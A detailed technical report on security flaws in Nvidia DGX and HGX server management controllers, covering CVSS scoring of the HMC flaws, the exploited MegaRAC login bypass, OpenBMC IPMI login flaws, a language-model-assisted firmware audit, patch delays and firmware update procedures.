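| Step | CVE-2024-0114 (Hopper) | CVE-2025-23337 (Blackwell) |
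|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Combined loss, L | 1 − 0.78 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.849 | 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915 |
| Impact | 5.97 | 5.87 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.50 × 0.85 = 1.48 | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.80 |
| Sum | 7.45 | 6.67 |
| Multiplied by 1.08 | 8.05 | Does not apply |
| Base score | 8.1 | 6.7 |

Changing one answer at a time separates the two effects:

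| | Scope changed | Scope unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss of confidentiality | 8.1 (Hopper) | 6.3 |
| High loss of confidentiality | 8.2 | 6.7 (Blackwell) |

The scope answer accounts for the whole drop, since the new confidentiality answer raised the score slightly. If Nvidia had kept the scope as "changed", the Blackwell flaw would have scored 8.2, slightly higher than the Hopper flaw. About half of the difference between 8.2 and 6.7 comes from the number for privileges, and most of the rest from the 1.08 multiplier.

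Nvidia changed its answer on whether the flaw's scope is "changed" or "unchanged". The best argument for "unchanged" is that Nvidia places the flaw in the HMC, which is also the component the attacker takes over. If the vulnerable component and the damaged component are the same, the scope hasn't changed.

But then Nvidia is wrong to say that the attack requires high privileges. CVSS defines these as privileges that give significant control over the vulnerable component, such as administrative control. A BMC administrator doesn't have that control over the HMC, and the purpose of the attack is to gain it. With the scope unchanged, the score would be 7.8 if the attacker needs only low privileges on the HMC and 8.4 if they need none.

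The alternative is to count the attacker's rights on the BMC and record that the damage falls on a different component, which gives a score of 8.2. Scorers often treat an escape from a virtual machine this way, counting the attacker's rights inside the virtual machine and the damage to the computer that runs it.

"High privileges" and "unchanged scope" are consistent only if the BMC and HMC count as a single security domain, in which an administrator of one is supposed to control the other. Nvidia might see the DGX GB200 that way, since it supplies both controllers. That view is harder to defend for the HGX servers in the same record, because their BMC may come from another company. If BMC administrators were supposed to control the HMC, there would also have been little reason to issue a CVE.

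Dropping the changed scope was probably a mistake, and 8.2 is a fairer score than 6.7. But Nvidia's change to the confidentiality rating looks right, because an administrator can presumably read everything on the HMC.

This matters to companies that set patching deadlines by severity, since a "medium" flaw can often wait much longer than a "high" one. They also can't check Nvidia's ratings of the two HMC flaws against NVD's, as GCVE's copies of the NVD entries mark both flaws as still awaiting analysis. NVD disagreed with Nvidia about the severity of most of the DGX H100 flaws.

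### Related flaws on the GPU boards

The February 2025 bulletin also covers CVE-2024-0141, a flaw in the GPUs' VBIOS. Cybersecurity Help writes that a remote administrator can write to an "unsupported registry", probably meaning a register, a small storage location in the chip that holds a setting. This can stop the GPU from working. Rewterz gives the score as 6.8. The flaw could be a nuisance for companies that rent out whole servers. heise reported that Nvidia had fixed it in HGX release 1.6.0 too, and that no one had reported attacks on either flaw. (Its article has the wrong year in both CVE numbers, so searching for them leads nowhere useful.)

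CVE-2025-33242, a flaw in the microcontroller of Nvidia's ConnectX-8 (CX8) network adapter, has a similar effect on the B300. According to GCVE (2026), an attacker could change unsupported registers and put the device in a bad state, causing denial of service and data tampering. Nvidia scored the flaw 5.9 because an attacker needs high privileges and favorable conditions, and gains no confidential information. In its bulletin of 24 March 2026, Nvidia tells owners to install version 1.4.

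SecuriTricks' *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) classifies this flaw as "Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks", meaning that debug mode lets someone bypass the protection of a system's configuration. It was the third CVE in about thirteen months in which Nvidia left debug access too open on a GPU system. It affects a different component from the HMC flaws and does different damage, so it probably doesn't share code with them. Still, Nvidia would benefit from checking every debug setting on a new board before shipping it.

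### Flaws listed under the DGX GB200 that are in the switches

CVE-2025-33179, CVE-2025-33180 and CVE-2025-33181, which Nvidia published on 24 February 2026, are flaws in Cumulus Linux and NVOS, the operating systems of Nvidia's network switches. Some databases connect them with the DGX GB200, but none is a BMC or HMC flaw.

In the GCVE (2026) record for CVE-2025-33179, NVD's configuration data marks NVOS as vulnerable and the DGX GB200, the hardware it runs on, as not vulnerable. A search tool that ignores the hardware's status will wrongly list the flaw under the DGX GB200.

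All three flaws let a user with few privileges run commands they shouldn't be able to. Nvidia scored CVE-2025-33179 at 8.0, while NVD scored it at 8.8 because NVD assumed that the attacker could be on any network. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026) lists 8.0 for the second flaw, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33181* (2026) lists 7.3 for the third. The flaws matter to owners of GB200 racks, which contain switches that run NVOS, but updating the BMC and HMC won't fix them.

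### Later bulletins and the Rubin generation

Nvidia appears to have published no further HMC bulletins between September 2025 and early December 2026, and no BMC or HMC bulletins for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Its bulletins from August and November 2026 covered other products. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) listed Nvidia's switch software again, along with its Triton Inference Server. A week later, the Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) listed the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, but no DGX or HGX server. The lack of a Rubin bulletin is weak evidence that Rubin's controllers are secure, because Nvidia publishes bulletins only for flaws that somebody has found and reported.

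A bulletin of 22 September 2026 covers the Nvidia Infrastructure Controller (NICo), software that automates the management of physical servers, and may matter more to the HMC than its title suggests. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports fourteen flaws in versions up to 1.9, all fixed in version 2.0. The worst, CVE-2026-65113, is a hard-coded credential with a score of 9.8, like the worst DGX-1 flaw in 2020. Others include a critical function that doesn't require a login and faulty certificate checks.

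NICo is software that manages physical servers, not a BMC, but such software usually needs BMC credentials to restart machines and install firmware. If NICo holds these credentials, an attacker who takes it over could become an administrator on many BMCs at once. That access would be enough to exploit CVE-2024-0114 or CVE-2025-23337 on any server with unpatched HMC firmware.

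## June 2025 to December 2026: real attacks, OpenBMC flaws and AI-assisted bug hunting

CISA's assessments of Nvidia's BMC and HMC flaws list no known exploitation, but attackers have exploited a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, lets an attacker bypass the BMC's login. On 25 June 2025 CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists flaws that attackers have used in practice. According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog.

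### The MegaRAC login bypass

Eclypsium found CVE-2024-54085 while studying AMI's patches for CVE-2023-34329, a flaw that let outsiders pose as the server's own host. Both flaws are in MegaRAC's Redfish service and let an attacker bypass the login by forging part of a web request. When SecurityWeek covered the disclosure, Eclypsium did not yet know whether the 2023 patch was incomplete or AMI had made a separate mistake.

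INCIBE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025) scores the flaw 9.8 under CVSS version 3 and 10.0, the maximum, under version 4. The GCVE record (2025) lists MegaRAC versions from 12.0 up to 12.7 and from 13.0 up to 13.5 as affected. It also includes CISA's judgment that an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software. Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers* lists possible consequences including ransomware, altered firmware, endless restarts and physical damage from excess voltage.

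AMI released patches on 11 March 2025, the day the flaw became public. Greenbone, which makes vulnerability scanners, reported that HPE and Lenovo had followed with updates. CISA added the flaw to its catalog three and a half months after AMI's patches. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-54085* (2025) lists 16 July, three weeks after that addition, as CISA's deadline for applying the fixes or stopping use of the product. The deadline applies to US federal agencies but not to the private companies that own most large GPU clusters. The catalog doesn't name attackers or victims, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw against GPU servers.

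Attackers had used BMCs long before 2025. Moore's timeline includes a 2017 flaw that became the most exploited bug in HPE's iLO controller, and the JungleSec ransomware of 2018. In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that lived inside iLO and could wipe the host's disks on command. When an owner tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed simulated the update, falsely reported success and stayed in place.

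### Which GPU servers had the flaw

Daily Security Review lists HPE's Cray XD670, the ASUS RS720A-E11-RS24U and systems from ASRock Rack as confirmed vulnerable. At least one of these, the Cray XD670, is an HGX server, built around Nvidia's board of eight H100 GPUs. The ASUS model is a general-purpose server.

Eleven days before AMI's patch, Nvidia had disclosed CVE-2024-0114, which could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HMC on the 8-GPU Hopper board. If an XD670 had old firmware on both controllers, an attacker could have gone from the management network to the GPU board's controller. Owners needed HPE's update to fix the AMI flaw and Nvidia's to fix CVE-2024-0114. There is no public report of an attack that combined the two flaws.

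Nobody seems to have publicly established whether CVE-2024-54085 affects the DGX line. Nvidia appears to have published no statement on the flaw. SecurityWeek names Nvidia among the companies whose devices contain AMI's BMCs, but that doesn't establish that any Nvidia product has this flaw. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* lists AMI's and NetApp's firmware among the affected products, but no DGX system.

The DGX A100 is the most likely to have the new flaw. It had the 2023 flaw, which Nvidia presumably fixed with the AMI patch that Eclypsium was studying when it found the new one. The DGX H100 very likely runs AMI firmware too. But using AMI's code doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable, since the flaws Eclypsium found earlier didn't affect the DGX-2. AMI's version numbers also don't match Nvidia's, so an owner would have to ask Nvidia or test the machine. Greenbone sells a test that probes a live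 BMC for the flaw.

### How Moore's team searched 282 firmware versions

Eclypsium had a leaked copy of AMI's source code, and Nvidia's OSR team reverse engineered a firmware image. In the summer of 2026, HD Moore, the founder of the security firm runZero, used language models to do similar work on a much larger scale. He presented the results in August at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences.

Moore's team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. It unpacked them with ordinary tools and no secret keys, and extracted a complete file system from 168 of the 374 files inside. It then decompiled the programs, turning machine code back into something like source code, and had language models check the result for mistakes. Each pass involved recording possible flaws and then trying to refute them. The team ran the surviving candidates in emulators, which imitate the BMC's hardware on an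 ordinary computer, and tested some on nine physical servers.

From 1 July to 2 August, the models processed 38 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Moore notes that the models wrote only 161 million of these, about 0.4%. The rest was mostly context that they read repeatedly. Half of the tokens were used to measure how many devices on real networks had the flaws. Unpacking and analysis used 5% and exploit development 6%, so the 38 billion figure greatly overstates how many tokens it takes to find flaws this way.

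The team confirmed 123 findings and rated 9 critical, 14 high and the other 100 medium, low or informational. Most of the 123 require a valid login. The team also documented 396 failed experiments. The findings cover 31 vendors, and some concern serial consoles and power equipment rather than BMCs. Nvidia is not among the eight vendors with the most findings.

A side experiment shows why the team didn't rely on a single model. Moore gave eight models the same piece of HPE's IPMI code and compared their reports with twelve issues that the team had checked line by line:

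| Models that found the issue | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| All eight | 6 |
| Seven | 2 |
| Five | 1 |
| Three | 1 |
| One | 2 |

Moore filtered out false alarms by counting how many models agreed on an issue. That is sensible when the models produce hundreds of leads, but strictly requiring agreement would have discarded the two issues that only one model found. In one of them, the controller never ties a session to the network address that opened it, which matters when an attacker wants to inject commands into someone else's session. Moore also advises rating severity by hand, since some of the models' reports were overstated.

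Reading the vendors' code turned up no known flaws in the third-party components bundled with it, but a separate tool produced nine candidate flaws, seven of them of this kind. The outdated qDecoder library that Eclypsium found in MegaRAC is the same kind of problem. Fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to try to make it fail, caused no crashes.

OSR found eighteen flaws in a single AMI image, which suggests that 123 findings across 31 vendors is far from a full count. Attackers could repeat the search, because vendors publish much of this firmware and the comparison included DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

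### How many controllers are open without a password

Moore also measured how many devices an attacker could take over without credentials, first using only previously known flaws and then adding the new ones from the study. He scanned the public internet and used an anonymized sample of devices inside company networks.

| | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the sample | 125,430 | 130,448 |
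| Open without a credential, earlier flaws only | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a credential, new flaws included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Send a password hash before login | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The third row leaves out devices whose passwords an attacker could guess from the hash, so the true share at risk is higher.

The two columns are hard to compare because the samples contain different kinds of devices. Nearly every device in the company sample is a BMC, but the public sample also includes serial consoles, power equipment and many decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers. Moore's scanner identified and skipped 27,796 decoys, but he left them in the total. Excluding them raises the public share from 2.0% to about 2.5% for the earlier flaws, and from 22.9% to about 29% when the new ones are included.

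That correction removes the gap between the internet and company networks for the new flaws, but not for the earlier ones. Moore attributes the lower internet figures partly to survivor bias. Attackers constantly scan the internet, so owners of easily exploitable devices exposed to it tend to fix or lose them. The corrected numbers fit this explanation well, since neither attackers nor owners had had time to act on the new flaws.

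Other published figures differ. In his DEF CON talk, Moore gave 8% rising to 21% for the internet and 12% rising to 30% for company networks, and said that these include default and weak passwords. The 21% figure is lower than the earlier 22.9% even though it counts more kinds of weakness, so the two talks must have used different data or definitions. TechSpot, quoting an email Moore sent before the Black Hat talk, reports that as many as 75,000 public BMCs have the IPMI hash flaw. The figure in Moore's slides is less than a third of that, and Lava's count, from a scan that BTW Media dates to May 2026, supports the lower figure.

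These figures cover all vendors together, so none of them gives a rate for DGX systems. The owner of a large GPU cluster may isolate its BMCs better than an ordinary company does, or may have a far more uniform fleet in which one flaw affects every machine. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that runZero released its scanner, OOBscan, as open-source software, so owners can measure their own networks.

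### Login steps that the controller skips or misreads

On 15 September 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let an attacker bypass the login or gain higher privileges. Moore found this class of flaw in controllers from several manufacturers.

An IPMI login is a conversation with a fixed order:

1. The client and the BMC agree on which algorithms they will use.
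2. The client names an account, and the BMC replies with a hash computed from that account's password.
3. The client proves that it knows the password.
4. The BMC opens a session with that account's privileges.

Each step depends on an earlier one. For example, the proof in step 3 is meaningless unless the BMC checks it against the password of the account named in step 2. The code therefore has to track how far each login has got and refuse any message that arrives out of order.

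In the flaws Moore describes, the code fails to do this in several ways. Some code accepts a later step when an earlier one never happened, or misreads the field that identifies the agreed algorithm. In OpenBMC, the code could check the proof against a default value instead of a real password. Another OpenBMC flaw let a message from the start of a login change a session that was already open. None of these flaws involves a memory error, so the compiler defenses that OSR found missing from AMI's firmware would not have prevented them.

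A related mistake affects messages sent after login. Even if the client and the BMC have agreed to encrypt and authenticate every message, the BMC decides whether to check each incoming packet by reading that packet's own header, which an attacker can write. Moore found this mistake in three separately written codebases, which suggests that IPMI is easy to implement incorrectly. TechSpot lists HPE, Supermicro and older Intel systems as affected.

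Google's security researchers had disclosed a similar OpenBMC flaw, CVE-2021-39296, in 2021. Vulners' *OSV:CVE-2021-39296* describes it as a way to bypass authentication with crafted IPMI messages and take full control. Its severity score was 10.0. OpenBMC's developers fixed it in five changes, but nearby mistakes stayed in the public code for another five years.

### Whether Nvidia's OpenBMC builds are affected

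There is little evidence that the login flaws affect DGX or HGX systems. TechSpot reports that they affect OpenBMC and "OpenBMC-derived systems from H3C and Nvidia", without naming an Nvidia product. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected implementations, including OpenBMC and AMI MegaRAC, but not Nvidia by name. The Nvidia product in Moore's tables is BlueField-3, a network processor, and TechSpot is probably referring to it.

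The BMCs of the DGX GB200 and GB300 probably run OpenBMC. If Nvidia built them with OpenBMC's standard IPMI service, they most likely had the flaws when runZero disclosed them. But Nvidia may have left that service out, turned it off by default or rewritten it. Nvidia appears not to have confirmed or fixed the flaws publicly for any DGX or HGX system, so owners should treat these machines as possibly vulnerable. Owners can remove this risk by turning IPMI off, where the machine allows it.

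A clean result from OOBscan would not rule out a vulnerability, because Moore left one of its OpenBMC tests off by default. That test can take an hour or more per machine. If his own internet scan used the default settings, it may have missed some vulnerable OpenBMC controllers.

### BlueField-3

BlueField-3 is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. Nvidia uses it in some DGX systems, including the B200, to handle network traffic and security functions in place of the host. The card has its own BMC, separate from the server's.

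Moore's table divides an attack into five steps: getting a session without an account, going from low privileges to administrator, going from administrator to root on the BMC, changing the BMC's firmware, and running code on the host. It rates each device on each step, and a rating can be "not established". BlueField-3's inclusion therefore shows that Moore's team assessed it, but not that an attacker can complete all five steps. For the devices as a group, Moore concludes that attackers can combine flaws to get administrator or root access, that changing the firmware is difficult, and that running code on the host is harder still.

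The team physically tested servers from only two vendors, apparently HPE and Supermicro, so the BlueField-3 results probably come from emulation or from reading the code. The "host" on this card is presumably the card's own processors, so an attacker who completed every step would be on the network card, well placed to interfere with traffic, but would still need a way into the server.

Nvidia published a BlueField bulletin in July 2026, while the team was still doing much of this work. The bulletin is unlikely to cover the flaws that runZero disclosed two months later, so BlueField-3 owners who installed the July update may still be vulnerable to them.

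### One tool with the keys to every BMC

The owner of a large cluster controls its thousands of BMCs through management software such as the Nvidia Infrastructure Controller (NICo). NICo manages bare-metal servers, which are whole machines that a company assigns to one customer at a time.

Besides the critical hard-coded credential that Nvidia disclosed in September 2026, Security NEXT lists five high-severity and eight medium-severity flaws in NICo. One lets attackers insert commands into NICo's database queries, and another lets them insert commands into its operating system's command line. Nvidia hasn't said what the hard-coded credential gives access to. If NICo stores BMC logins in its database, the database flaw could expose them.

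Such software weakens network isolation and separate passwords, two of the best defenses for BMCs, because it has to reach every BMC and needs every password or an equivalent key. Moore recommends a separate network segment for each BMC, so that an intruder on one can't attack its neighbors, but software with a route into every segment weakens that defense too.

An attacker may be able to misuse the software without taking it over. *OSSA-2026-025* (2026), an advisory from the open-source cloud project OpenStack, describes a flaw in Ironic, the project's tool for managing bare-metal servers. A user with permission to deploy a server could include raw IPMI commands in the deployment instructions, and Ironic would send them to that server's BMC. The user had neither the BMC password nor a route to the management network, but Ironic had both.

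Some companies that rent out whole servers block the internal channel between host and BMC so that a customer with full control of the host can't take over the BMC. A flaw like Ironic's can undo that precaution by giving the customer another route to the same BMC. The advisory describes access to the BMC of the server being deployed, which is much less than an attacker could gain by taking over NICo.

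Cluster owners should therefore patch management software like NICo at least as quickly as the BMCs. This is usually easier, because updating one service doesn't interrupt every GPU server.

### Whether leaving MegaRAC reduced the risk

Nvidia probably moved to OpenBMC with the GB200, and if it did, there are good reasons to think its customers benefited. They would no longer inherit flaws in AMI's own code, including the one that attackers have exploited. Nvidia could also fix flaws itself instead of waiting for a supplier's patch.

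Open code also gives defenders the kind of access that Eclypsium and OSR got through leaks and reverse engineering. When ransomware attackers leaked AMI's source, criminals could read code that most buyers of servers with AMI firmware could not. Anyone can inspect OpenBMC, and Moore's team could run its full software in an emulator to watch how it handled sessions. A buyer with enough skill could do the same before choosing a server.

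Since 2021, OpenBMC has twice had critical login flaws in the same part of its code, and the second group went unnoticed for years even though the code was public. Publishing code improves security only if capable people review it. Attackers can also study a public fix and exploit the flaw in products that don't include the fix yet.

The problem of shared code remains with OpenBMC. Moore lists Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia and H3C among the companies that build on it, and says operators of very large data centers use it too. Each company has to merge fixes into its own version, much as AMI's customers do.

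IBM's 2026 bulletins show that such flaws continue to reach finished products. According to IBM, CVE-2026-7868 lets a read-only user of an OpenBMC controller become an administrator, and CVE-2026-7254 lets anyone on the network disrupt the BMC's web service without logging in. IBM scored the first flaw only 6.5 because it counted an effect on integrity but none on confidentiality or availability. That looks too low, since an administrator can presumably read the BMC's data and turn the server off. Rating the impact on all three as high would give 8.8. Neither bulletin establishes that Nvidia's build has the same flaw.

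The KEV catalog is weak evidence that OpenBMC is safer than MegaRAC. MegaRAC has been in millions of servers for many years, so attackers have had more reason to learn it. Monitoring that can detect an attack on a BMC is also rare, so attacks on OpenBMC may have gone unnoticed. As more manufacturers adopt OpenBMC, it will become a more attractive target.

The move probably reduced the risk somewhat, mainly because Nvidia gained control over its own fixes. The benefit depends on Nvidia releasing fixes quickly, and its silence about the September flaws is not a good sign. Turning off IPMI may matter more than the choice of firmware, since Moore expects it to remove most of the attack surface with either firmware. But it would not have stopped CVE-2024-54085, which is in Redfish. Moore found five more flaws in various makers' Redfish and web services, one of which gives an attacker root access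 without a login.

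## How a firmware fix reaches a running cluster

A fix protects a server only after the owner installs it, and several companies may have to act first. After Eclypsium reported CVE-2022-40259, the command injection flaw in MegaRAC's Redfish service, AMI passed the fix to each server maker. Gigabyte announced new firmware on 13 December 2022, but Nvidia didn't publish the bulletin listing the DGX A100's fixed version until 30 June 2023.

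With OpenBMC, the project's developers take AMI's place, and Nvidia can start work on a fix as soon as they publish it.

DGX owners download the firmware from Nvidia's Enterprise Support Portal. Anyone can read the security bulletins, but the portal is meant for customers, so someone who bought a used DGX may have trouble getting the firmware.

### Updating a DGX H100

Before an update, the operator drains the server by sending it no new jobs and letting the current ones finish or save their progress. Nvidia's instructions for the DGX H100 and H200 require all GPU activity to stop. Even running nvidia-smi, the usual command for checking on a GPU, can prevent the GPU's startup firmware from updating. A heavy workload can disrupt the update and leave a component unusable, so the update software warns the operator if the server is too busy.

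The operator then works through these steps:

1. Compare the installed versions with those in the new package.
2. Update the BMC and restart it, which takes a couple of minutes.
3. Update the rest of the motherboard tray, including the SBIOS.
4. Update the GPU tray, including the HMC, the GPUs and the NVSwitches.
5. Switch the server off and on, then check the versions again.
6. Copy the new BMC and SBIOS firmware over their backup copies.
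7. Shut the server down and unplug all its power supplies for five to six minutes.
8. Update the network adapters and, if necessary, the drives and the host's security chip.

The BMC is updated first, presumably because it installs the firmware for the other components. Nvidia's update order for the newer DGX B300 also starts with the BMC.

Until the operator completes the sixth step, the backup copy still contains the old firmware, and its flaws could return if the BMC had to start from that copy. An operator in a hurry might skip the step because the server already runs the new firmware by then.

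The version check in step 5 relies on the BMC's report, which an intruder in control of the BMC could falsify. Even a genuine update may leave accounts that an intruder has added.

Nvidia's sample commands create another small risk. They send the BMC password but use the "-k" option, which skips the check of the BMC's certificate. An attacker who can impersonate the BMC on the management network could capture the password during the update.

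### How long the server is out of use

Nvidia estimates that it takes about 90 minutes to update the two trays and another 30 for the network adapters. Its *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* gives more exact times for updating from the previous release to the July 2026 one.

| Part | Time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| BMC | 24:44 |
| SBIOS | 8:00 |
| Control chips on the motherboard | 18:15 |
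| Control chips on the midplane, which connects the trays | 13:31 |
| Whole motherboard tray, updating parts in parallel | 68:35 |
| Whole motherboard tray, one part at a time | 85:00 |
| Whole GPU tray | 11:11 |

These times vary. In the sample output in Nvidia's *Updating the BMC*, the BMC alone took a little over 36 minutes.

The restarts matter more than the minutes, because they determine whether work on the GPUs can continue. Nvidia lists three kinds:

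| New firmware | What starts it |
|---|---|
| BMC | Restarting only the BMC |
| HMC and the rest of the GPU tray, SBIOS | Switching the whole server off and on |
| Security chips (ERoTs) and control chips | Disconnecting the server from mains power |

The HMC flaws of 2025 are therefore more disruptive to fix than most BMC flaws, even though Nvidia scored them as less severe than the worst BMC flaws. A BMC fix takes effect after the BMC restarts, which in principle leaves the host running. But Nvidia's separate instructions for updating the BMC also include a system reboot, so operators shouldn't plan on patching BMCs while a job is running.

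Disconnecting the power requires a person in the data center or a power strip that the operator can switch remotely. On Lenovo's GB300 racks, the operator can trigger the same kind of power cycle with a command or from the BMC's web page.

Operators can sometimes skip part of an update. The July and November 2026 procedures for the DGX H100 use the same GPU tray package, so operators who installed it in July could skip the GPU tray update in November.

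Operators with older firmware need more time to update. Nvidia tells anyone moving from package 1.0.0 or 1.1.1 to 24.09.1 to install 1.1.3 first, "to include all critical security changes". Those who skip 1.1.3 have to perform a factory reset. If the reset restores the default BMC password, as it does on the DGX B300, the operator has to set a new one immediately.

A security fix can also require a factory reset. In BMC version 23.09.20, Nvidia turned off an IPMI login method that relies on MD5, an obsolete hash function. But according to the change log, this happens "after factory reset", so an owner who installed that version without a reset may still have that method turned on.

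### Going back to an older version

New firmware sometimes introduces problems, so operators need a way to return to the earlier version. The April 2024 edition of the DGX H100 guide, by Nvidia (2024), has a chapter on forcing a firmware downgrade, and the current edition still documents the procedure.

A downgrade also brings back every flaw the newer version fixed. Downgrading is a reasonable temporary measure if the new firmware keeps crashing, as long as the operator tracks which servers were downgraded. But the existence of the procedure suggests that at least some components accept older signed firmware, so an intruder with a BMC administrator's login might be able to bring back a flaw the owner had already patched.

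### How long owners waited

The delays below are estimated from public dates. Each runs from the day the flaw first became public, on any machine, to the date by which Nvidia had a fix for the system listed.

| Flaws | System | Public since | Fixed version | Fix available by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI flaws of 2020 | DGX-1, DGX-2 | 28 Oct 2020 | BMC 3.38.30 and 1.06.06 | 28 Oct 2020 | None |
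| Hard-coded RSA key | DGX A100 | 28 Oct 2020 | BMC 00.13.16 | 1 Dec 2020 or mid-2021 | 34 to 245 days |
| Three AMI flaws that Eclypsium found | DGX Station A100 | 13 Dec 2022 or earlier | BMC 2.01.00 | 23 Mar 2023 | About 100 days |
| The same three | DGX A100 | 13 Dec 2022 or earlier | BMC 00.20.04 | 30 Jun 2023 | About 200 days |
| Seven BMC flaws that OSR found | DGX-2 | 19 Dec 2022 | BMC 01.08.00, probably | 23 Mar 2023 | 94 days |
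| Fourteen BMC flaws that OSR found | DGX Station A100 | 19 Dec 2022 | BMC 2.09.00 | 8 Feb 2024 | Up to 416 days |
| Buffer overflow in the IPMI code | DGX-1 | 19 Apr 2023 | BMC 3.39.3 | 19 Apr 2023 | None |
| CVE-2023-34329 and 34330 | DGX A100 | Jul 2023 | BMC 00.22.05 | Dec 2023 | About 5 months |
| Fifteen BMC flaws | DGX H100 | 28 Aug 2023 | BMC 23.08.18 | 28 Aug or 20 Sep 2023 | None, or 23 days |
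| Two of those fifteen | DGX A100 | 28 Aug 2023 | BMC 00.22.05 | Dec 2023 | 3 to 4 months |
| CVE-2024-0114 | HGX 8-GPU Hopper | 4 Mar 2025 | HGX 1.6.0 | 4 Mar 2025 | None |
| CVE-2025-23337 | GB200 | 16 Sep 2025 | 1.3, probably | 16 Sep 2025 | None, probably |

In October 2020 SecurityWeek reported that the DGX A100 would get its fix in the second quarter of 2021. But the Vulners database's record of Nvidia's bulletin lists 00.13.16 as the fixed version, and Nvidia's index dates the bulletin's last revision to 1 December 2020. Nvidia had probably named the version by then, months ahead of its plan.

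AhnLab's *NVIDIA (DGX Station A100, DGX Station A800) Products February 2024 Security Update* (2024) lists the fourteen flaws on the DGX Station A100 and matches them to BMC version 2.09.00. Earlier firmware may have fixed some of them, and the wait for those would then have been shorter than 416 days.

Nvidia's August 2023 bulletin gives 23.08.18 as the fixed BMC version for the DGX H100. But Nvidia's change log links the bulletin to version 23.09.20, and its upgrade instructions mention 23.09.20 and 23.05.11 but not 23.08.18. Owners may therefore have had to wait for 23.09.20, which, judging by its number, dates from 20 September, the day the CVE records appeared.

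Sources also give different dates for when CVE-2024-0114 became public. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-9730 · Nvidia · Nvidia Hopper Hgx* (2025) gives 28 February 2025, while Nvidia's index gives 4 March. The later date fits better with the CVE record, which appeared early on 5 March UTC.

When Nvidia chose the disclosure date, it usually had a fix ready for the first machine it named. The long waits came when an outside team published first, or when Nvidia disclosed a flaw on one machine and fixed related machines later. Nvidia partly controlled the second kind of delay, as with the two flaws that the A100 shared with the H100.

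Nvidia could keep a flaw secret for as long as the fix took, so "None" doesn't mean that it worked quickly. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) shows that Nvidia reserved the number on 2 December 2023, fifteen months before using it. Companies often reserve numbers in batches, though, so the date doesn't show when Nvidia found the flaw.

The first DGX package with the HMC fix isn't established, so DGX H100 and H200 owners may have received it later than HGX owners.

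### From a released fix to an installed one

There seem to be no public figures on how quickly owners install Nvidia's BMC and HMC firmware. Nvidia could count downloads, but a download doesn't show how many servers an owner updated. Cluster owners know how quickly they update their own servers but have little reason to publish that.

Indirect evidence suggests that some owners take a long time to install fixes. Moore's 2026 survey found that 8.3% of devices inside company networks had known flaws that an attacker could exploit without logging in, although this figure covers all makers. Nvidia's November 2026 instructions still included an update route for servers whose BMC firmware dated from May 2023. Nvidia may have left outdated text in place, or it may still have customers who need that route.

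Some owners never hear about a fix. A user on Nvidia's forum for the DGX Spark desktop computer was surprised to come across a May 2026 bulletin that no one had mentioned there. Nvidia replied that it doesn't automatically repost bulletins in the forum. Large clusters have staff to follow bulletins, but universities and smaller companies with a few DGX machines may not.

### HGX owners depend on two companies

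A DGX owner gets the firmware for both controllers in one archive. For an HGX owner, Nvidia's fix for the GPU board and the server maker's fix for the BMC may arrive months apart. Installing each fix as soon as it arrives interrupts the cluster twice, while waiting to install them together leaves one flaw unpatched for longer.

Nvidia's board firmware may also pass through the server maker. For CVE-2024-0114, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) tells owners to install HGX firmware 1.6.0 or later. Dell tells its customers to get GPU firmware from Dell's support site by searching for the GPU model, so they have to find out which Dell package contains HGX release 1.6.0 or later.

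Some installation problems are specific to one server maker. For example, Dell's firmware package for the HGX H100 board may fail if an administrator starts it through iDRAC while the server is off, because iDRAC can't detect the GPU board then.

Cisco warns owners of its UCS C880A M8 GPU server that suppliers can replace or withdraw firmware, and tells them to check its current compatibility information before deployment. An owner who installs new board firmware directly from Nvidia might therefore run a combination that the server maker hasn't tested.

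For the Hopper flaw, at least, owners can check for themselves whether the fix is installed. The CVE record lists the HMC's version names next to the release numbers, and the newest affected version is HGX-22.10-1-rc67. The HMC should show the same kind of name whichever company packaged the update. The July 2026 DGX release has rc83.

The BMC has no similar shortcut. Nvidia's bulletins don't cover Dell's iDRAC or the BMCs of Supermicro and HPE, so an owner who follows only those bulletins could have a fully updated GPU board in a server whose BMC has a critical flaw.

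### What Nvidia publishes and leaves out

Nvidia lists its security bulletins on its product security website and offers email alerts. It began publishing some bulletins on GitHub on 1 October 2025 and promised to add older ones gradually, according to a copy of the repository's front page. The repository includes files in CSAF, a standard format that lets a company's software check new bulletins against a list of the company's machines. This only works if the product names are correct, and those in the record for CVE-2025-23337 were not.

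According to Nvidia's current notice, the company "will only publish" bulletins on GitHub from 1 October 2026, but customers can still find all of them on its website. This is confusing, though "only" may refer to the file formats. Nvidia is already using GitHub. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) and its report on Nvidia's AIStore storage software both link to bulletins there from 24 November 2026, although neither bulletin concerns a BMC. Until Nvidia clarifies the wording, owners should follow both sites.

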